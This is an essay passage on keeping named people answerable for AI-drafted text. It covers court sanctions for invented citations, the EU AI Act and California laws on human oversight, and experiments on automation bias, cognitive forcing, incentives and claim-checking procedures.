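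The proof also exists in Lean, a language in which a small program can check whether each step follows from the ones before. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, reported the next day that it had passed this check. An independent audit by Go Check Yourself, *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), then rebuilt the proof from its source files and ran it through three checkers, all of which accepted it. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement concerned Hilbert spaces, since mathematicians had already found counterexamples in the broader class of Banach spaces in the 1980s. When they removed the word "closed" from the statement, which makes the claim false, the proof failed as it should.

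The theorem contradicts two 2023 preprints in which the mathematicians Per Enflo and Charles Neville claimed the opposite. Enflo had constructed one of the Banach-space counterexamples, so anyone judging by reputation had good reason to believe him over a language model. But the checked proof makes reputation irrelevant, because anyone with a computer and some skill can rerun the check.

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem their paper claimed. A checker also doesn't test whether a result is new. The mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers.

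A check can also succeed without anyone understanding the proof. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Six checkers have accepted it, but no human has read it. In Hila's terms, mathematicians have reliabilist knowledge that the hypothesis is true but not reflective knowledge of why. The invariant-subspace proof is only 3,753 lines long, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea has published a step-by-step explanation of its construction.

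### What the author is better placed to know

A proof checker can't establish when the lorries began arriving late. Without a drivers' log, the best evidence is what the analyst remembers from her visit and the notes she took. She may misremember, but she could correct that by rereading her notes or calling a driver, not by rereading the model's draft.

Her intentions are harder for anyone else to check. Suppose she counts a delivery as late if it arrives more than a day after the promised date, and the draft defines lateness as more than an hour. The model may have picked the more common definition, and she may decide it is better, but the draft is still wrong about what she meant by "late" when she counted the deliveries.

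With values, it is unclear what a model's accuracy would measure. If the report has to recommend either faster deliveries or easier shifts for the drivers, a model may estimate the cost of each better than she can, and she may be right to accept its figures. But nobody has an answer key for how much speed she would give up for the drivers' sake, so there is no *q* to put into the break-even sum. Even if there is a correct answer about what the company ought to do, a sentence beginning "I recommend" has to state what she recommends.

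Her colleagues could have trusted the draft on the penalty total and her on the month without deciding whether she or the model was more reliable in general.

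## Rules that keep a named person answerable

Most rules on generated text name someone who must answer for it, on the assumption that a person who will be blamed for an error will look for errors before signing. Few try to settle who knows best on a particular question. The rules differ in how much work the signer must do before signing, and in whether anyone could later find out that the signer had skipped it.

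### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure made signers answerable for their filings in U.S. federal courts long before ChatGPT. Anyone who signs a filing vouches that existing law or a non-frivolous argument supports it, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) explained in a letter to the Senate. Judges can punish signers whose filings fall short, including people who represent themselves.

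In 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 between them and write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. When their opponents and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers at first stood by them and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. Castel punished them for this as well as for the original filing.

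These details come from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that the legal researcher Damien Charlotin began compiling in 2025. He generally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on invented material. The database held 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most of the cases involve people without a lawyer.

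The quarterly numbers have fallen this year, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the unfinished fourth quarter. Counts for recent quarters may still rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. He credits the decline largely to better models and tools. If he is right, we can infer little from the decline about whether the threat of sanctions has made lawyers check more.

#### What counts as checking

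A California appeals court addressed this question in *Del Biaggio v. Bansen* in July 2026. During breaks in another trial, a lawyer had used AI to add quotations to a brief, some of which were fictitious. He said he had asked his paralegal to verify them. She said she had checked an earlier draft and thought he had verified the additions himself.

The court fined the lawyer $1,500 and held that his plan would have been inadequate even if it had worked, because California lawyers must personally read the cases they cite and the state bar's guidance calls for a lawyer, not an assistant, to review AI output. The judges also thought the quotations should have made him suspicious, because they stated exactly the point he wanted to make and he had not found them when he researched the same issue earlier. Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026)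 reprints the court's reasoning.

Other courts accept less. Since December 2025, Judge Nina Wang of the federal court in Colorado has required everyone who helped draft a filing to sign a statement on whether they used AI. Her *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (Wang, 2025) requires them to certify that the filer "or another human" reviewed any AI-drafted language for accuracy. The paralegal's check would apparently satisfy that part of the order. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court, is a little stricter. Its *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires someone responsible for the document to verify the text.

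Courts also disagree about whether readers need to know that a lawyer used AI. In *Disclosure and Certification Requirements*, Palk tells filers in western Oklahoma to name the tool and certify that they have checked its work. New York's courts issued a guide in October 2026 that asks lawyers to verify every citation and document the check, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026). It does not ask them to disclose their use of AI. New York's approach seems better aimed at the problem, because a record of the check would show whether somebody opened the cases, while a disclosure identifies only the program the lawyer used.

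On 20 November, the Tenth Circuit federal appeals court in Denver posted a rule that takes effect at the start of 2027. Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that filers who use AI will have to certify that a human has verified all authorities and quotations. If they don't, the court can strike the document, treat the affected argument as waived, dismiss the appeal or impose a fine.

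The Tenth Circuit would be the first of the 13 federal appeals courts with a separate AI requirement. According to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), the Fifth Circuit considered one in 2024 but dropped it after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough. The Tenth Circuit's clerk agreed that lawyers already had to check their filings, but said the court kept receiving AI-assisted filings that nobody had checked properly.

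#### Real cases, false descriptions

A lawyer can comply with a narrow rule about quotations and still mislead the court. In January 2026, the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case, complained that their opponents' brief contained made-up quotations and legal claims. The next day, the opposing lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the corrected brief still contained the false statements, without the quotation marks.

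Catching this required reading the decisions and comparing them with the brief, which the defendants did. A search for the case names would not have caught it. Lawsuits have an advantage over most office work here because the other side has a reason to find mistakes and can look up the same decisions. But a person without a lawyer may not have the time or training to check an opponent's brief this way.

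### Judges whose staff used AI

Judges also sign documents that other people draft. In July 2025 two federal judges issued or withdrew orders that their staff had prepared with AI. The errors in those orders mattered more than errors in a lawyer's filing, because a court order takes effect even if no one else believes it.

On 30 June, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion that misstated the outcomes of cases and contained invented quotations. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research, although Neals had told his staff not to use generative AI for this. Neals (2025) explained in a letter that every opinion was supposed to go through several levels of review, but this early draft reached the public docket before it was reviewed. Defence lawyers pointed out the errors on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion.

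On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued an order temporarily pausing a state law on diversity programmes in schools. The order named people who had no part in the case and misquoted state law. One of his clerks had used the AI tool Perplexity to pull together information from the case file, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. Wingate said the order was a draft that had skipped the usual review.

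Neals already had a ban on AI and a review procedure, but the opinion still went out under his name. He has since put the ban in writing and strengthened the review. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that Wingate now requires a second independent review, with a printed copy of every cited case attached to the final draft. Printing the cases is a simple way to make checking visible, provided the copies come from a court database, because the lawyers in *Mata* produced copies of cases that did not exist.

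Rule 11 applies to lawyers and litigants, not to judges. The federal courts' interim guidance, issued eleven days after Wingate's order, recommends that judges and staff independently verify all AI output and states that they remain accountable for it. It recommends only that they consider whether to disclose AI use, so the parties may never learn that a model helped write a ruling against them.

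### Authors and reviewers of research

Soon after ChatGPT's release, some researchers listed it as an author on their papers, so scientific publishers had to decide whether to allow this. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, rejected the idea in 2023, reasoning that an AI tool can't take responsibility for a paper, declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) reached the same conclusion. It requires authors to agree to answer for the accuracy and integrity of the work, which a model can't do.

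Under both policies, the human authors are responsible for everything in the paper, including any text a model produced, and must disclose how they used the model. The ICMJE also tells them to review such text carefully because it can sound authoritative and still be wrong. Punishment falls to journals, which can reject or retract a paper, and to the author's employer, because neither body can punish an author directly.

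These policies rule out the excuse that the model wrote it, but nobody has to show an editor that they read the references. If a paper has six authors, each may also assume that another author read them.

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before or without peer review, has tried two stricter measures. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a peer-reviewed journal or conference had already accepted them. Moderators were receiving hundreds a month, many little more than annotated lists of references, and could no longer assess them all. The rule moved the checking to journal and conference reviewers, who may be just as short of time.

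Thomas Dietterich, the section's chair, announced the second measure in May 2026. It targets authors who did not check a chatbot's output. If a submission contains indisputable evidence of this, such as invented references or a leftover remark from the chatbot, its authors are banned for one year. After that, they can post only papers that a peer-reviewed venue has accepted. The penalty is severe enough to make authors look for those signs, but it gives them no reason to look for other errors, because a false claim with a real reference leaves no such evidence.

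Reviewers are also responsible for their text. ICLR, the machine-learning conference whose reviews Abdulhai and colleagues examined, told authors and reviewers for its 2026 meeting that they were responsible for anything a model contributed and had to disclose its use. The conference allowed reviewers to use models, so the share of generated reviews doesn't show how many people broke the rules. Reviewers may also have read their generated reviews closely. But a paper's authors usually don't know who reviewed it, so they can't hold that person to account themselves.

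### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act addresses the problem in two places. Articles 14 and 26 concern people who oversee "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 50(4) concerns generated text that someone publishes to inform the public.

#### People who oversee high-risk systems

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of possible automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

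Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. An employer that uses a model to rank résumés therefore needs someone who can reject the ranking.

The overseers are real people, but the Act doesn't require the employer to tell applicants who they are. Large companies that break these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The company pays the fine, not the overseer, so it at least has a reason to provide the training and time.

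Article 14's clause on automation bias covers only awareness of the bias, and an overseer can be fully aware of it and still have it. The students in Skitka's flight simulator knew that the aid could be wrong and still relied on it too much.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before they were due to start in August. The dates now are as follows, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) and the European Commission:

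| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Disclosing generated text on matters of public interest (Article 50(4)) | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on generated content, for systems already on the market before August 2026 (Article 50(2)) | 2 December 2026 |
| Oversight of stand-alone high-risk systems (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight of high-risk systems built into regulated products (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 August 2028 |

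#### Publishers who take editorial responsibility

Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about a matter of public interest must now disclose that AI generated it, unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper that uses a model to draft a report on a council meeting can omit the label if an editor reviews the draft and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility for it.

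The exception lets a publisher take responsibility for a text instead of labelling it, which makes sense if the review is real. The Commission's guidelines require a real review. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, a cursory check is not enough, and the publisher loses the exception if AI makes material changes after a person has signed off.

Readers can't tell whether the editor spent an hour on the article or only claimed to have read it, because it is unlabelled either way. A regulator would need the publisher's internal records to find out. The responsible party can also be a company, so the article doesn't have to name a person. The analyst's report falls outside both sets of rules because it is an internal document and the model that drafted it was not making or informing a high-risk decision.

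### Two California laws

California has two narrower laws, both already in force. Each covers a single decision or document, so it is easier to specify who must do what.

#### Doctors who refuse to approve treatment

Health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an AI tool may not deny, delay or change care on the basis of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision, and they must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. State regulators can fine insurers that break the law, and a wilful violation can be a crime.

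California already required insurers to give the treating doctor the name and telephone number of the professional responsible for a refusal. Together these rules come close to providing what the analyst's colleagues lacked, because someone outside the insurer who knows the patient can call the person who made the decision and argue about the evidence.

A doctor can sign a decision without looking at the case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out claims where the test did not match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up payment for routine tests. A review that short would hardly meet SB 1120's requirement to consider a patient's history. But regulators could enforce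 that requirement only if insurers recorded how long each review took or which files the doctor opened.

#### Police officers who sign generated reports

Some police forces use software that drafts reports from the audio of officers' body cameras. Under SB 524, in force since January 2026, the report must disclose the use of AI and identify the program. The officer must sign the report to confirm that they have reviewed it and that its facts are true. The force must also keep the first generated draft for as long as it keeps the report, and record who used the program and which footage the draft was based on.

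Like the analyst, the officer witnessed the events and receives a fluent account of them from a program that did not. If the draft states that a man reached for his pocket before the officer spoke, and the officer remembers the opposite order, the signed report may contain the program's version. California treats the final report, but not the draft, as the officer's statement. This protects an officer who corrects the draft, but it also makes any error left in the report the officer's own once they sign it.

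The requirement to save the draft is the most useful part of the law. A defence lawyer with access to the draft can compare it with the signed report and the footage, and ask the officer in court why something was changed or why nothing was. An unchanged draft doesn't prove that the officer failed to read it, because it may have been accurate. But if an obvious error in the draft remains in the signed report, the officer's signature will be hard to defend.

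The criminal penalty is less useful here. California officers commit a crime if they file a report containing a statement they know to be false. An officer who signed without reading the report, or who has come to believe the generated version, did not know the statement was false.

### Can the named person do the checking?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that called for such oversight. Some banned fully automated decisions, some required that officials be free to override the algorithm, and some demanded that human involvement be "meaningful". Drawing on earlier experiments, he concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and they often override it in the wrong cases.

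Green also argued that this kind of oversight can do harm. An agency may get approval for a flawed system by promising that a person will review every decision. When the review fails, that person takes the blame, so the law has created a moral crumple zone. He proposed that agencies should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that their form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

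Newer evidence supports much of this. The physicians in the trial in Pakistan had the kind of competence and training Article 26 calls for, but those who saw flawed recommendations still did worse. The failure in the judges' offices in 2025 was different, because the offices had several layers of review but the drafts bypassed them.

But Green's conclusion seems too strong for some of the work described here. The dermatology physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues kept most of their correct answers when the model's answers contradicted theirs, which is poor protection but much better than none. A lawyer doesn't need to outperform the model to find out whether a case exists, because she can look it up. Green's evidence came largely from predictions that nobody can check at the time of the decision, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime.

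#### Three conditions for a real approval

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* lists three conditions for substantive approval: access to the evidence, the power to request checks and a real ability to override. These can help separate the hopeful cases from the others. According to the paper, explanations and confidence scores do not meet the conditions by themselves, because they have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI.

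The rules above do fairly well on paper:

| Who answers | Evidence to check against | Further checks | Power to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Published court decisions | Can read any cited case | Can delete any sentence |
| Overseer under the AI Act | Whatever the system's design lets them see | Depends on the employer's support | Required by Article 14 |
| Doctor at an insurer | The patient's records | Can request more information | Only a qualified professional may refuse care |
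| Police officer | Memory and camera footage | Can replay the footage | Can rewrite the draft |

None of these rules guarantees the time to use the powers they give. The reviewer with 60 drafts and one hour could have every source and full authority to reject a draft, but her approval would still be a formality for the drafts she had no time to read.

According to the framework, whoever selects the evidence can also shape a decision without having the right to approve it. If a model drafts a refusal and picks the three pages of a patient's record that support it, the insurer's doctor has the power to decide but starts from the model's selection. SB 1120 partly guards against this by requiring the decision to take into account the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation.

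The analyst's manager would fail the first condition if he approved the report from the draft alone. With her notes attached, he could at least see that she had dated the first late deliveries to March. If he also knew she had objected, he would have a reason to check her notes.

### Does liability make people check anyway?

Defenders of these rules can accept most of this and still want a name on the document. Someone who expects to answer for an error has a motive to look for it, and if no one is named, there may be nobody with that motive. The lawyer in *Del Biaggio* could have read the cases but chose not to, and a large enough penalty might have persuaded him to read them.

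Some experimental evidence supports this. Skitka and two colleagues reported in 2000 that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, rewards combined with feedback also led participants to reject more of the wrong answers, though they still accepted more than half.

The size of the penalty matters too. Suppose a lawyer needs three hours to check a brief and could earn $200 an hour doing something else, so that checking costs her $600. If she risks only a $1,500 fine, checking is worth the money only when skipping it carries more than a 40% chance of being fined (600/1,500). If the court can dismiss the appeal and her client would then sue her for $100,000, checking is worth the money when the chance of that is above 0.6%. Lawyers also care about professional pride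 and public embarrassment, so few would decide on money alone. But the calculation suggests why the Tenth Circuit's power to throw out an argument or an appeal may give lawyers more reason to check than its power to fine.

Liability works best on people who control their own time. The lawyer can turn down work or file a shorter brief, but the reviewer can't take four hours when she is given one. A heavier penalty may only make her more anxious about the drafts she hasn't read. A penalty would be more likely to change her workload if it fell on the manager who assigns her work, or on the company, as it does under the AI Act.

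Liability also depends on someone discovering the error. Opposing lawyers read briefs, and treating doctors can challenge an insurer's refusal. At the retailer, the analyst was already answerable for the report and believed the month was wrong. More liability might have made her refuse to sign, but it would not have given her colleagues any new reason to believe her.

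## Working procedures that keep the author in charge

In the team meeting, the analyst's colleagues had only a confidently written draft and her word to go on. A working procedure can help them decide by recording what she knew and where she learned it. Other procedures are meant to stop the analyst from adopting "April" without noticing. Some come before the model answers, some during drafting and some just before release.

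### Before the model answers

Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt quick judgements. Researchers call such steps *cognitive forcing* and have adapted them to AI, so that people have to think before they can see or accept a model's answer. The simplest version is to record your own judgement first.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this idea before chatbots were common. Its 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its recommendation and an explanation immediately, while others had to commit to an answer first, wait for the recommendation or ask for it. The table shows how well they picked the ingredient.

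| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice. They didn't reduce overall accuracy. Participants found them no more mentally demanding but rated the system as more complex. The different steps had similar effects, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

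Answering before consulting the model gives only partial protection. The dermatology physicians who did so still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the model disagreed. But answering first also leaves a record, so if the analyst writes "first late deliveries: March, visit notes, page 2" before she opens the model, she and her colleagues can later compare that line with the draft.

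Newer tests of forcing steps are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three such steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They worked especially poorly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested steps meant to make people examine a model's plan for a writing task. The researchers gave 214 people a model's plan and draft for each of five tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error that carried over into the draft. After a first look, one group had to say what the model had assumed in a step of the plan. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did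 both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

According to the abstract, the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. People who answered it accepted fewer faulty drafts than the "what if" group, but they did not differ significantly from the control group. In an analysis adjusted for personal traits and task differences, their odds of judging a draft correctly were 0.45 times the control group's.

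That adjusted analysis is puzzling because it exactly reverses the order of the four groups in the raw results and makes the tasks with errors look easier, when the raw results show they were harder. The researchers may have coded right and wrong judgements the wrong way round. If so, the adjusted result supports using the question about assumptions; otherwise, it counts against using it. Participants' opinions are a poor guide to what works, because they found the "what if" question more helpful even though the people who answered it accepted the most faulty drafts.

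### While the text is drafted

Interface designers can also change how generated text enters a document. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, built a text editor around five design patterns meant to preserve authorship:

- The model makes a suggestion only when the writer asks for one.
- Each suggestion is at most one sentence long.
- The model imitates the writer's style, using a sample of earlier writing.
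- The model acts as a coach on tone and audience, not as a co-author.
- Suggestions stay grey until the writer accepts them.

In one study, 176 people wrote an email on their own, a proposal with ordinary suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", a style coach. For half of them, the suggestions also imitated their own style.

Writers felt less ownership of the assisted texts than of the email, by 1.03 points out of seven for the proposal and 0.85 for the cover letter. They also found the work easier, by about 0.9 points, while the quality of the writing changed little. The coach did not prevent the loss of ownership. Imitating the writer's style restored 0.43 points of ownership, and the writers whose style was imitated also used about five percentage points more generated text.

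That last result could be bad for accuracy, because a writer who uses more of the model's text and feels more ownership of it may be less likely to question it, especially if "April" appears in a sentence that sounds like her. The study measured ownership but not whether writers noticed errors. Everyone who had assistance got short, grey suggestions on request, so the study did not test the effects of those three patterns.

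Accepted suggestions turned black like the rest of the text, so a colleague reading the finished document couldn't tell which sentences the model had written. The researchers propose permanent marks for future editors, which would help more in the analyst's meeting.

#### Measuring similarity

Another approach is to show writers how closely their text resembles the model's. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, first measured this resemblance in 47 people who wrote about a short story by O. Henry, with and without AI suggestions. One of their measures was *Jaccard similarity*:

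similarity = number of different words in both texts / number of different words in either text

The average score rose from 0.093 without a suggestion to 0.108 with one. Sentence structure and positive or negative tone also moved closer to the model's text, but a measure of overall meaning did not change significantly. Most of the effect came from an analytical task in which the model supplied a complete answer. In a creative task where the model supplied just an outline, only the tone changed reliably. Asking for an outline may therefore preserve more of an author's own wording, though the different tasks could also explain the result. The suggestions did not reliably save time or effort.

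The researchers then built an editor with bars that rise and fall as the draft becomes more or less like the model's text. They tried it with four students and no comparison group. One student worked to bring the bars down, while another saw the scores and decided they "could rely more on it".

Similarity is a poor guide to accuracy. "The delays began in March" and "The delays began in April" share four of their six different words, which gives a score of 0.67. The similarity bar hardly moves if the analyst corrects the month, but it falls if she keeps the error and paraphrases everything else.

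#### Small steps and edited plans

Some software students found their own ways to regain control. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) followed 43 students through a semester in which teams designed and built a web application with AI. Some ended up with code they could not understand. One of them, when stuck, checked the model's answer by asking a second model, which kept giving similar answers.

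Students who kept or regained their judgement described asking the model for small steps that they could test one at a time, and editing its plan before it wrote any code. They also kept chats short, started a new one when the model went off track, and asked it to explain its code. The analyst could similarly start by asking for a six-line outline, where a wrong month is easier to notice than in four pages of prose, then correct the order of events and request one section at a time.

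These habits also depended on knowledge. One team let AI write nearly everything until the project, in a member's words, "failed spectacularly". The whole team then spent three hours watching a tutorial on their framework and concluded that the model couldn't handle the framework without more guidance. Others said that reduced requirements gave them time to look things up, or that a lecture on working with AI made them reconsider how they used it.

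The evidence consists of the students' own accounts, so nobody knows how much each habit helped. The course also changed its deadlines and taught a similar way of working halfway through. One student who adopted short chats still described a "heavy reliance" on AI.

### Paying people to think for themselves

People may also accept a model's answer because checking it isn't worth their time. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this as a formula. Suppose a right answer earns a reward *r*, a wrong one costs a penalty *f*, and working out the answer yourself takes effort worth *c*. Someone who wants to maximise their overall gain will accept the model's answer if

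P(model right) ≥ P(person right) − *c* / (*r* + *f*)

With a reward of €10, a penalty of €10 and effort worth €4, the last term is 0.2. A person who would be right 90% of the time on their own gains by accepting answers from any model that is right more than 70% of the time. Paying them a bonus of *c* / P(person right), here about €4.44, for each right answer they work out themselves would remove this incentive to defer to a less accurate model.

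The researchers tested such bonuses with 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. Participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to accept the answer or classify the image themselves.

| Payment for a right answer | Accepted the AI's answer | Right overall | Right on images where people usually beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6p | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
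| 3p, plus 3p for classifying it themselves | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p for classifying it themselves when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

The fixed bonus backfired because many people chose to classify an image themselves but then gave the AI's answer, which earned them the extra money if it was right. This happened in 45.4% of cases with the fixed bonus, compared with 17.3% without a bonus and 31.8% with the targeted one. Some of these people may have reached the same answer independently, but others admitted using the AI's answer for the money.

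Both bonuses clearly made people less likely to accept the AI's answer outright. The evidence that the targeted bonus improved accuracy is weaker. Its overall gain was one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, that could easily be due to chance, although the paper reports it as highly significant. Even the larger gain on images where people usually beat the AI is uncertain with groups this small. People with the targeted bonus also reported a heavier mental load and finished fewer images, averaging 23.6 compared with 25.4 without a bonus.

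An employer could pay such a bonus only if it later learned which answers were right. It would also need to know when people are likely to do better than the model. If the retailer paid the analyst for every change she made to the draft, she would have a reason to change the penalty total even though it was already right.

### Before the report is released

A *claim record* could settle the disagreement about March without any bonus. The version below is an illustration, not a tested standard.

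1. Before using the model, the analyst writes down the main facts she is sure of and where each one comes from.
2. She goes through the finished draft and lists every claim that would matter if it were wrong.
3. She gives each claim a source outside the draft, an owner who can answer questions about it, and a status such as "confirmed", "contradicted" or "open".
4. If she and the draft disagree, she and a colleague open the source. Neither the draft nor a second answer from the model counts as one.
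5. She records her decision and the reason for it, and attaches the record to the report.

For her report, it might look like this:

| Claim in the draft | Source | Owner | Status | Analyst's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The delays began after the April move | Visit notes: first late deliveries in March | Analyst | Contradicted | Change to March |
| The penalty payments total €5,450 | The three payments in her notes | Colleague who noticed the difference | Confirmed | Keep, and correct the total in the notes |
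| The new warehouse caused the delays | Drivers' opinion that it may have made them worse | Analyst | Stronger than its source | Report it as the drivers' opinion |
| A delivery is late after one hour | Her rule when counting: one day | Analyst | Contradicted | Restore her rule |
| Other retailers had similar delays | None | Nobody yet | Open | Remove unless someone finds a source |

The record sometimes corrects the analyst, as it does with her total. If she had lost her notes, she would list her memory of the visit as the source for March, with the status "unconfirmed", and could state in the report that the start date needed checking.

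In the meeting, her colleagues could have looked at the page about March instead of weighing her confidence against the draft's wording. General warnings failed to protect people in the co-writing studies, so a specific entry may work better. Separate authority labels worked well in AI agents' memories, but people may ignore a label more readily than software does.

The main drawback of the record is the time it takes. If the report contains 30 important claims and each takes three minutes to check, the record takes an hour and a half. Exact page numbers would make checking faster, which may also reduce overreliance. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

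#### Testing the checker with planted errors

A completed record doesn't prove that anybody opened the sources, because a hurried reviewer can write "confirmed" 30 times. Asking people how they work may not reveal much either. The answers to Cassee and colleagues' multiple-choice survey questions gave little sign that students had surrendered their judgement.

A company could instead plant known errors in copies of old drafts and count how many a reviewer finds in her usual working time. If it plants 20 and she catches 13, her catch rate is 65%. This too is an illustration, not a tested standard, though Ghosh and colleagues similarly used planted errors to test how well people reviewed drafts.

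A test with 20 errors gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. She caught 13, so her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%, and the company shouldn't rank reviewers by small differences. The total also doesn't show which kinds of error she misses. She might have caught nine of ten wrong sums but only four of ten wrong dates. The company should also count the correct statements she marks as wrong, because someone who rejects every sentence would catch all 20 errors.

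She can also use the result to estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose she found 26 real errors in the same drafts. If she catches real errors at the same 65% rate, the drafts contained about 40 (26/0.65), and about 14 remain. The estimate will be too low if the planted errors were easier to find than the real ones.

Such a test could also help the reviewer with 60 drafts and one hour make the case for more time. If she catches 65% of planted errors with four minutes per draft and 20% with one minute, she can show her manager how many more errors she misses without the other three hours. She should know in advance that such tests take place, and nobody should send out a copy with planted errors.

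### Is the extra friction worth it?

Most of these procedures deliberately make work slower. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is necessary for important decisions, because a smooth interface that gives a single fluent answer encourages people to accept it without thinking. It proposes showing users several models that disagree, including one that acts as devil's advocate, and leaving the final judgement to the user.

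They offer this as an argument with hypotheses to test, not as a finding. One hypothesis is that friction helps until people become overwhelmed and defer to the model again. They would not add friction to simple searches or to urgent decisions in which nobody has time to intervene. A debate among several models about April would add no evidence, but it might prompt the analyst to open her notes.

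Busy people may switch the friction off or find a way around it. Participants in most of these experiments couldn't skip the forcing step, but an employee can type anything into a box marked "your own judgement". The people who collected the fixed bonus by repeating the AI's answer show how easily a required step can become a formality. In Judge Neals's office, a draft reached the public without the required review.

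A company can reduce this problem by requiring extra checks only where an error would do serious harm. The reviewer can't check all 60 drafts in an hour, but if five of them could make someone lose money or a job, checking those for four minutes each takes 20 minutes. Someone still has to choose the five, and will sometimes choose wrong.

Little is known about how these procedures would work in an ordinary office. The main experiments on forcing steps, design patterns, similarity measures and bonuses all used online participants doing set tasks, usually in a single session. Four students tried the similarity bars, and the small steps and edited plans come from a university course. None of these studies followed employees who had to answer for their own reports, or checked whether people still used a procedure after several months. The retailer could begin to find out by running the planted-error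 test before it introduces the claim record and again six months later, with new errors and the same time limit.
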